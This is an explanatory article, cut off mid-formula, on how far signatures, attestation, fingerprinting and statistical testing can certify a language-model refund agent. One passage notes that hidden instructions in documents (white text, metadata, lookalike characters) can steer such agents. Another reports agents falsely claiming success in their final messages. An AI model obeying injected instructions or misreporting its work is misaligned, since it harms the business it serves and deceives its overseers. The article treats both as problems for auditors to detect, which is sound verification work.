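# What a behavioral certificate for a stochastic AI agent could honestly attest

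## What a certificate says, and why an AI agent is hard to certify

A behavioral certificate is a signed statement that an AI agent has a certain property under certain conditions. The agent here is the whole deployed system, meaning a language model together with its prompts, tools, memory and settings. Laboratories certify electrical goods and auditors certify accounts so that people who cannot run the tests themselves can rely on someone who has. An agent built on a language model is harder to certify because it may act differently when it gets the same request twice, or when the request is slightly reworded. An issuer can still check and sign some statements about such an agent, but no amount of testing would be enough to support others, and the two kinds can be worded very similarly.

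Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. For each request, the agent looks up the order in the shop's database, compares the case with the written refund policy, and then pays through a payment tool, declines, or passes the case to an employee. It handles 100,000 requests a month and can pay up to $200 on each. The agent fails when it pays a refund that the policy forbids. Rude replies and refusals to pay customers who were owed money don't count as failures here, though the shop would presumably care about both. If one request in a thousand ended in a forbidden refund, the shop would make 100 such payments a month and lose up to $20,000.

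### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a testing firm examines the refund agent and signs a statement about it. The firm is the issuer. The shop is the relying party, because it will connect the agent to its payment account based on that statement. The subject is the agent in one exact configuration, since a new model or a rewritten prompt makes a different system. The claim is the property that the firm attests, for example that forbidden refunds occur on no more than a stated share of requests. The conditions specify the refund policy, languages, tools and mix of customers for which the claim holds. If the firm tested only English-language requests about clothing, the shop can learn little from the results about how the agent handles Spanish-language requests about phones. The evidence, such as test records, lets a third party check the firm's reasoning and disagree with it.

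A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key could have computed for a given text. It shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a general format for signed digital statements. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein", so the relying party still has to apply its own rules to the issuer, the proof and the subject. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) gives the example of an employer's system that checks a university degree before a hiring decision. A valid signature shows the employer that the university issued the degree, but not whether the university examines its students properly. Likewise, the testing firm's signature would be valid even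 if the firm had tried the refund agent on only ten easy requests, or on none.

### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

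The temperature, T, controls how much randomness enters the response. Suppose the policy forbids a certain refund and, at T = 1, the model gives "decline" a probability of 90% and "approve" 10%. The same forbidden refund then goes through about one time in ten. At T = 0.5, the odds against "approve" rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so it comes up about 1.2% of the time. At T = 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, whether or not it is the right one. If the model had given "approve" 60% at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0 would have raised the error rate from 60% to 100%.

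The issuer may not be able to choose the temperature anyway. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its guide to Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic removed the temperature setting from that model, so any value a developer sends has no effect. Where the setting exists, changing it can change how well the agent performs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A test at temperature 0 would have been a poor guide to how well that agent performs when used as its developers intended.

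Output varies at temperature 0 too, as Anthropic warns developers in its reference documentation. The fullest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. Working from left to right, a computer gives 0.1 for 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1, but 0 for 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects how the software splits up its long sums. Many engineers had thought the cause was parallel calculations on graphics chips finishing in different orders, but He showed that when a model generates text, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests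 computes exactly the same numbers. A different batch size gives scores that differ in their last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can decide which one is chosen. The answer to a refund request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model,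 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement.

Such small differences can grow more in an agent, because the output of each step becomes input to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, then developed into different strategies.

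Developers of serving software, the programs that run models for users, adopted the fix within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of 34%. If the seed, the number from which the program derives its random draws, is fixed, the mode gives repeatable output even above temperature 0. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The equivalent mode in vLLM, another serving program, is still a beta feature. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the operator has to switch it on, it needs particular hardware, and it may run more slowly; the developers list the models on which they have validated it. A fixed order within each batch does not remove all variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates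 Training-Inference Mismatch* finds that output can also vary with the number of graphics chips the model is split across, and proposes routines that prevent this. An issuer who wants to attest that the refund agent gives repeatable output must therefore name the serving software, its mode and the hardware layout, none of which a shop controls if it rents its model over the internet.

### Repeatable and predictable

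Suppose the shop gets all of this right, and the refund agent now always gives the same answer to the same input. This makes the agent repeatable, so anyone who disputes a refund can replay the case exactly. But the next customer will send a message nobody has typed before, about an order nobody has tested, and repeatability gives no information about how the agent will respond. Anticipating its response would require the agent to be predictable, meaning that its behavior on some inputs is a good guide to its behavior on others. Randomness and dependence on context both make an agent harder to predict, and batch-invariant arithmetic removes only the randomness.

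Small changes of wording show how much the two properties can differ. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave agents 1,530 questions in arithmetic, competition mathematics and document research, then rewrote each question in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Some rewrites changed the wording, either by paraphrasing the whole question or by replacing two or three common verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, meaning the order of sentences, the layout, or the presence of an irrelevant sentence. Changes of wording led agents to depart from their original answer more often than changes of presentation did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Ordinary run-to-run noise should affect both groups of rewrites about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The result still calls for caution because most of the ten models were small, the gap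 fell to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, and a small model judged whether each change of wording had kept the meaning. Some of the changed answers may have been correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

Stronger models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the temperature set to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Its effect varied widely between models, and the newest ones were in general only modestly better. One of the two benchmarks simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. This benchmark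 has 26 tasks and uses a language model as judge, so it cannot provide a failure rate for any actual shop, but it does suggest that the refund agent's failure is a realistic concern.

The effect of wording also depends on the behavior. *Read and Ignore (2026)* describes a small pilot with ten runs per wording. In 60% of runs under the original prompt, one model said that it needed an instruction. It said so in none of the runs under one rewording and in all of them under another. Other behaviors in the pilot, such as one model's habit of producing files, recurred under every wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences (2026)* compares 262 decision prompts with their paraphrases and reports no statistically reliable shift in four models. An issuer therefore cannot reuse a figure for sensitivity to wording from somebody else's test. The average can also stay steady while individual answers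 flip in opposite directions, so a finding about the refund agent's overall failure rate may hold after rewording even where a forecast about a single customer would not.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) compares several sources of variation in agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, by clicking and typing. A strong agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. The researchers first removed randomness from three smaller models with temperature 0 and batch-invariant arithmetic, and counted the tasks each model solved on every repeat. The count rose by 20 for one model and by 19 for another, and fell by 20 for the third. They then left the randomness in place and changed other things for three stronger models. The table gives the net change in the same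 count, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic differences on the screen | −10 | −20* | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | +48* | +22* | +9 |
| A plan drawn from earlier runs | +15 | −15* | +19* |

Clearer instructions were the only change that helped all three. The researchers wrote those instructions with the scoring program's criteria in mind, so part of the gain may come from telling the agents how they would be scored. Even so, clear instructions matter for refunds too. If the shop's policy allows the return of "lightly used" goods, the agent has to interpret the phrase, and it may do so differently in different runs. The issuer also cannot count forbidden refunds until someone has decided what the policy forbids.

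### Five kinds of claim

Some claims about an agent have to hold across more of this variation than others. Most claims an issuer might want to sign fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | What the issuer asserts | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity claim | This party signed these exact files, and they have not changed. | The vendor signed the refund agent's prompt and tool files on December 1, and they are unchanged. |
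| Execution claim | A particular signed system produced a particular output. | The signed refund agent produced the approval of a $140 refund on a particular order. |
| Rate claim | Failures occur no more often than a stated rate, at a stated confidence, on a stated population of tasks. | With 95% confidence, the agent pays a forbidden refund on at most 1 in 1,000 requests of the kind the shop received in November. |
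| Limit claim | Software outside the model blocks certain actions, whatever the model outputs. | The payment server rejects any refund above $200, whatever the agent asks for. |
| Disposition claim | The agent is inclined to behave in a certain way in general. | The refund agent is honest and will not try to get around the policy. |

Variation in the agent's output does not affect an identity claim, because the file is the same on every run. It does not affect an execution claim either, because that claim concerns one past event. A limit claim holds however the output varies, as long as the blocking software works and the agent has no other way to pay. However, the shop cannot learn from any of the three whether the agent follows the refund policy. The vendor's signature would be just as valid on an agent that paid every forbidden refund, and the $200 limit would not block a forbidden refund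 of $50.

Rate claims do address the policy. They account for randomness by counting failures over many requests, and for context by stating which population of requests they cover. A rate measured on November's requests may not hold for the returns that follow Christmas. A disposition claim such as "honest" has no stated population, so it covers every message any customer might send, including those written by people who have studied how to deceive the agent.

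## Identifying the agent: signed files and attested execution

A certificate covers the refund agent in one exact configuration. Because the agent's replies may look much the same after someone changes the model or the prompt, the issuer has to identify which agent it tested before describing how that agent behaves. Software companies have long used code signing to handle a similar problem. Code signing works well for an agent whose files the issuer can read, but badly for one whose model runs on somebody else's servers.

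### Hashing, signing and logging

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same 60-gigabyte model by comparing 64-character hashes.

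Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows how to sign a language model. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key and saves the signature as a separate file beside the model. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again, compare the results with the manifest, and check the signature against the signer's public key. In Red Hat's example, the user signs a small IBM model, confirms that it verifies, and then deletes one settings file. Verification now fails, even though the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, have not changed. A single signature over the whole list also prevents someone from combining the weights from one release with the settings from another, which separate signatures would allow.

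A signature is reliable only if the signer controls the key, and people lose keys. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, addresses this problem by using keys that exist only briefly. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties the account to a new key held in memory. The program signs the manifest and records the signature in a public log. Anyone can detect altered or removed entries by recomputing the log's hashes. Each entry has a timestamp, so a verifier can confirm that the signature dates from the short period when the certificate was valid, and the service doesn't need to revoke certificates later.

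An attacker who took over the testing firm's account could still sign a refund agent in the firm's name. The false signature would appear in the public log, where the firm could find it by monitoring the log. Sigstore leaves this monitoring to others, and warns that misbehavior by its own services might go undetected if no third party does it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted all this to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a stable signing library and advised users to check the signature every time they use a model, whether they are uploading it, building it into an application, or training another model from it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that followed two months later. The signed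 list can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The format also reserves a section for custom annotations, which was not yet supported. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025.

Google, which helped write the library, says users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model and the signature would still verify. Google also wants to extend signing to evaluation results, which would tie a test score firmly to a model.

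### What an agent's manifest must add

The refund agent is much more than its weights, so its manifest needs an entry for everything that can change its behavior. Most of these entries are closely related to something the issuer cannot hash in advance.

| Part of the refund agent | What the manifest should record | What it cannot fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, number format, tokenizer | Nothing, if the issuer can get the files |
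| Prompts | Full text of the instructions and the refund policy, with any text that software inserts automatically | The customer's messages |
| Tools | Code versions of the order lookup and payment tools, and the descriptions of them that the model reads | What the order database returns |
| Memory | A snapshot, plus the rules for what the agent may store and read back | Whatever it stores after signing |
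| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed rule, length limits, serving software and its mode | Effects of server load, unless the mode removes them |
| Guardrails | Code and thresholds of the filters, and the weights of any model they use | Inputs that the filters have never met |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a similar list for model providers. It requires a provider to commit to the weights in the number format it uses, the hidden prompts, the templates that assemble the final input, the sampling rule and the stopping rule. Everything except the weights is small, so an issuer has little excuse for leaving it out. The number format is easy to forget, but it matters because providers often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory and money, and the quantized model may choose different words.

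### A certified driver and an uncertified file

An outage in July 2024 showed what can go wrong with the items in the right-hand column of that table. CrowdStrike's security software for Windows, the Falcon sensor, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, millions of Windows computers crashed after the sensor read a new content file.

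The sensor had passed certification. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company puts each new Windows release of the sensor through Microsoft's hardware certification program, and that the tests use the content files of that date. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends customers new content files that specify which attack patterns the sensor looks for. It classes these files as configuration data, not code, and distributes them without a new certification.

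The fault had been in place since February. One type of pattern was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read it. The July 19 file had a real criterion there, so the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but the checking program was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. The company has since made the sensor check the length of the list, begun testing each new pattern inside the component that will read it, and introduced staged releases.

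A signed agent that reads an unsigned context has the same gap, but wider, because CrowdStrike's file had a fixed format with countable fields, while an agent's context is free text. Any part of that text may influence the decision, and some of it comes from people asking for money. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a language model that scores grant applications, and lists white text, document metadata and lookalike characters among the places where an applicant could hide instructions to it. A customer could hide instructions in a PDF receipt in the same ways.

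Legitimate changes can also go undetected. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60. If the policy text is in the manifest, verification fails until the issuer signs the new version. If the agent looks the policy up in a database, every signature stays valid while the agent applies rules that nobody tested. The issuer should therefore put text that changes slowly into the manifest. For the rest, the shop can store a hash of everything the agent read alongside each decision, so that an investigator can later establish what the agent read. Such a record would not have prevented a crash like CrowdStrike's, but it would have made the cause easy to find.

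### What attestation shows about a running system

A signed manifest identifies the agent that the shop is meant to run. To show that a server is running that agent, the shop needs remote attestation, which relies on a hardware-isolated part of the server called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what it holds. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it, called the measurement. A remote relying party sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the measurement and that number.

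According to Bicakci, the relying party then checks three things: that the signature traces back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, that the measurement matches software it already trusts, and that the random number is the one the relying party just sent. Without the last check, an operator could switch the software and keep presenting an old report.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) builds a testing protocol on this. The protocol suits a problem the refund agent's issuer could easily face, where the vendor will not hand over its weights and the testing firm will not reveal its test cases because the vendor could train on them. The enclave starts from a published software image, generates an encryption key, and attests to both. After both sides check the attestation, the vendor sends its model and the testing firm sends its test code and data, all encrypted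 so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave hashes the model, code and data, then runs the tests in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurement. It publishes one aggregate result in a public log, with an attestation that binds the result to the three hashes.

After the audit, when a customer opens a session, an enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a fresh attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. In certificate terms, this is an execution claim with a test score attached. A customer who received a bad answer could show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced the answer, and perhaps that the audit missed something.

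The prototype was slow. It ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics chip (GPU), and produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU. According to the paper's price table, a hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor (CPU) and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Doing without a GPU raised the cost by a factor of 21.7, and using the enclave raised it by a further factor of only 2.2. The paper's text gives 21.7 as the enclave's cost relative to GPU inference, which doesn't match the table.

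Since then the GPU has largely stopped being an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production system on GPUs with built-in enclave support would cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured overhead of only about 20% on NVIDIA's H100. Bicakci reports that Microsoft already runs a language model service of this kind, with a public policy listing the approved model, software and system prompt, and that Anthropic has published a design for one. The main restriction now is hardware, because GPU enclaves exist only on certain NVIDIA chips. Song notes that they do not cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, which run a good deal of commercial inference.

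The protocol has a weakness that cheaper hardware does not fix. In an optional step, the enclave quantizes the vendor's model and attests that the small version came from the large one. The vendor can then have the small version audited and deploy the large one. In the prototype's results, the quantized model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the unquantized one 58.9%, although a difference in context size also contributed to the gap. The attestation does not show that the two versions behave alike, so an issuer would do better to test the version that will handle refunds.

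Attestation also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, because every report depends on the manufacturer's keys and on the isolation working as designed. Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation of commercial enclaves by observing side effects of the computation, sending malicious interrupts and tampering with memory. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, sophisticated physical attacks fall outside the protection that NVIDIA declares for the H100, and the company operating the machine is best placed to attempt one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the model and the test data.

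### Models whose weights nobody outside can hash

A vendor can offer attestation without revealing its weights, since only the enclave needs to hash them. Without attestation, a shop that rents a model over the internet sends a request to a model name and receives text. The provider may have saved money by substituting a smaller model, quantizing the advertised one, shortening the context or reducing the reasoning effort.

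One proposal is for the provider to sign every answer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each output. The final signature covers hashes of the request, the output and the weights. According to the draft, dated March 2026, no production system signed its outputs this way. Such signatures would stop an intermediary from altering an answer and the provider from denying it later. They would do less against a dishonest provider because, as Song points out, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Sharif's format has a field for a hardware attestation, which would provide most of the format's value against substitution.

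Outsiders can also test the service. Gao and colleagues sampled many answers from commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and compared them with answers from a reference copy. According to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), 11 of 31 endpoints gave a distribution of answers that did not fit the reference weights. A mismatch can result from quantization or a software bug as well as from fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went unnoticed for weeks, during which some English prompts received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The cause hardly matters to a relying party, because in each case the system that answers differs from the one in the certificate.

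Newer tests are very cheap. Bruckner repeatedly asks a model for a random number, color or city, in four languages. Language models are poor at producing random answers, and each is biased in its own way, so the distribution of one-word answers works as a fingerprint. He collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35. With the full set of questions, the method can be tuned to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 queries, both rates rise to 10.6%. The method cannot handle models that always use hidden reasoning before they answer, because the answer is then not a direct sample. This excludes some of the models that a shop might most want to use.

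A provider could also divert only some of the traffic to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests for this by requesting random digits and strings. When 30% of requests went to another model, the test detected it in 85% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that a pilot had shown to be distinguishable.

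Both studies also compared companies that offer nominally the same model. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 such pairs differed by more than the usual distance between genuine and substituted models. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15, using a more sensitive test that responds to quantization and software details. A certificate that identifies the refund agent's model only by name therefore covers several measurably different systems, only one of which the issuer has tested.

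All these methods need a reference that the tester trusts. For an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run the reference themselves. For a closed model, the only reference is the vendor's own service, so the tests can expose a reseller that cheats but not a vendor that has quietly changed its model for everyone. Comparing today's fingerprint with last month's would reveal a large change, but the issuer has no independent way to tell which fingerprint came from the advertised model.

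### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

A tester who has the weights can do much better than compare distributions. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on the randomness in sampling coming from a seed. Many serving programs draw a random number g for every token in the vocabulary, multiply it by the temperature T, add the result to the token's score z, and pick the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the usual temperature formula. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and calculate which token should have come out.

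The provider reveals the seed, and the verifier feeds the whole recorded answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. At each position it compares the token v that it would have chosen with the token c in the record:

margin = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_c + T·g_c)

In the earlier example, the model gives "decline" a probability of 90% and "approve" 10% at T = 1. Scores of 2.2 and 0 produce those odds. Suppose the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "decline" and 1.1 for "approve". The totals are 2.5 and 1.1, so an honest provider's record should contain "decline", with a margin of zero. If it contains "approve", the margin is 1.4, much more than rounding would normally explain. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks "approve" one time in ten.

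Rounding differences between machines, which also make identical requests diverge at temperature 0, still cause occasional mismatches, but over 98% of tokens matched exactly in the honest runs. A single token is seldom conclusive, so the method averages the margin over many tokens and compares it with values from setups known to be honest. Within 300 tokens, it separated 4-bit quantized models from honest ones almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of the three models, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the honest setups included different kinds of GPU, but became detectable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

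A variant compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. The provider has to record and send the snapshots. The comparison shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could therefore produce an answer by other means, run it through the right model afterwards, and pass.

Both variants require the weights and the full prompt. An auditor allowed onto the vendor's premises could have both. A shop renting a closed model has neither, and it usually lacks the seed too. For open-weight models on rented servers, anyone who can run the model can use Token-DiFR today by sending requests at temperature 0, where sampling involves no random noise and the check therefore needs no shared seed.

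### Why proofs of inference are still expensive

Cryptography can let a verifier check that a particular model produced an answer without having the weights, re-running the model or trusting a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model computed this output from this input. If the proof also hides the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

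To construct such a proof, the provider rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. It then answers random challenges that it could meet only by luck if any intermediate value were wrong. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives four reasons why this takes so much more work than the computation itself. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, which these proofs cannot use directly. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, and together these can far exceed the size of the model. The provider must encode and hash all that data, or process it in some equally laborious way. And when the data outgrows the chip's memory, moving it back and forth takes more time.

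Proving times have nonetheless fallen fast. *zkLLM* (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, although a newer one. This is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. Anthropic's FlashProve proves roughly 111 tokens a second on one H100 for a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Song reports that this takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal deployment takes to read the same text. Less specialized setups are much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for only 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, takes 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

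Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If each refund request needed one such proof, the shop would pay $6,400 a month for 100,000 requests. Generating the proofs would keep between three and four GPUs busy around the clock and produce about 14 terabytes of proofs a month, each of which takes 19 seconds to check. An agent that calls its model several times per request could need several times as many proofs. Some shops might pay that, but an enclave costs about a fifth more than ordinary inference and gives comparable assurance, provided the relying party trusts the chip.

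These proofs have drawbacks besides their cost. Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its top choice of token matches the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. The shop would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and the issuer would have to test it. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and the system does not check random sampling.

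Schemes that need less computation also prove less. Guo and colleagues propose that an auditor send random requests that look like a customer's and demand proofs only for those. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects only 1% of the cheating answers it examines. Each audited request then has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider. Since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, about 3,000 audits catch the provider with 95% probability, however many requests the service handles. The extra load is about 1%. Song checks random pieces of the computation behind an individual answer, and his method works for models running in their normal number format. At his default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The check is good enough to deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it cannot support an execution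 claim about one disputed refund, because "approve" and "decline" may differ by a single token.

### What the refund agent's issuer can sign

If the shop runs an open-weight model, the issuer can sign an identity claim that the complete agent consisted of these weights, prompts, policy text, tools, settings and guardrails, with these hashes, on December 1. If the agent also runs in an enclave that records its inputs, the shop can back an execution claim for each refund, such as that this agent read this message and this database record and then approved $140. The execution claim would not cover whether the database record was true, because neither the enclave nor a proof of inference can show whether the parcel really came back.

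If the shop rents a closed model without attestation, the issuer can sign for the shop's own files but can make only weaker claims about the model, such as that the vendor's service reported a certain model name during the test and that a fingerprint taken on December 1 matched one taken in November. An honest certificate would present these as observations of the service on two dates. It should not list the model's name among the hashed files, as though the issuer had examined the model.

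None of these statements is about good behavior, and more cryptography would not change that. Bicakci writes of his own design that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". The hash, by design, doesn't show what an edit does to behavior either. It changes completely whether someone corrects a comma in the refund agent's prompt or deletes the word "not" from "do not refund opened software". The issuer can tell that the agent is no longer the one it tested, but not which edit was made. To learn how the edit affects refunds, the issuer has to give the agent requests and count the failures.

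## Measuring a failure rate and stating its upper bound

To turn a count of failures into a rate claim, the issuer first has to define a failure and the population of requests the rate covers. An issuer who does this after seeing results can make almost any agent look good, often without meaning to. Once both are defined, the issuer draws a sample of requests, fixes the number of runs, grades the runs, and then computes the bound.

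### Setting up the test

The testing firm has to define a forbidden refund in enough detail that two people grading the same case would agree, even on a phrase like "lightly used". It should also check what the definition leaves out, because an agent that declined every request would never pay a forbidden refund and would get a perfect result. Similarly, control programs trained by trial and error can avoid every safety violation by ending each test episode immediately. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as a failure if the program either breaks a safety limit or misses its goal. The refund certificate can keep its narrower definition, but it should then report how many requests the agent paid, declined and passed to an employee.

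The population might be all 100,000 requests that the shop received in November. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in real use, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The firm therefore draws its sample at random from the shop's own list. It recreates each case with the order record and policy as they stood that day, and connects the payment tool to a dummy account. In conversations with several turns, the agent may ask something that the real customer never answered, so a person or a program has to play the customer, which makes the test slightly less representative of the November requests.

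The firm also fixes the number of runs and decides how it will treat runs that crash or nobody can grade. Before each run, it restores the agent's memory to the same starting state so one case cannot influence the next.

Grading should rely on the payment record, not on the agent's closing message. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents' final messages on professional tasks with what had happened. On 97 tasks, it reports between 17 and 55 confirmed false claims of success per agent.

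### The bound after a clean test

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of the requests in the population. The firm draws n requests at random and runs the agent once on each. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

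(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. The bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean runs, each on a different request | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Forbidden refunds a month at that rate |
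|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 |
| 59 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 in ten months |

The first row reflects a common practice, letting an agent act unattended after ten approved actions, which Taneja and Weber (2026) criticize in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Their company sells software that sets such thresholds. They also warn against reading 25.9% as the probability that the next action fails. If someone considered every failure rate equally likely before the test, that probability would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The 25.9% means that ten runs are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

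If the agent fails k times in n runs, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

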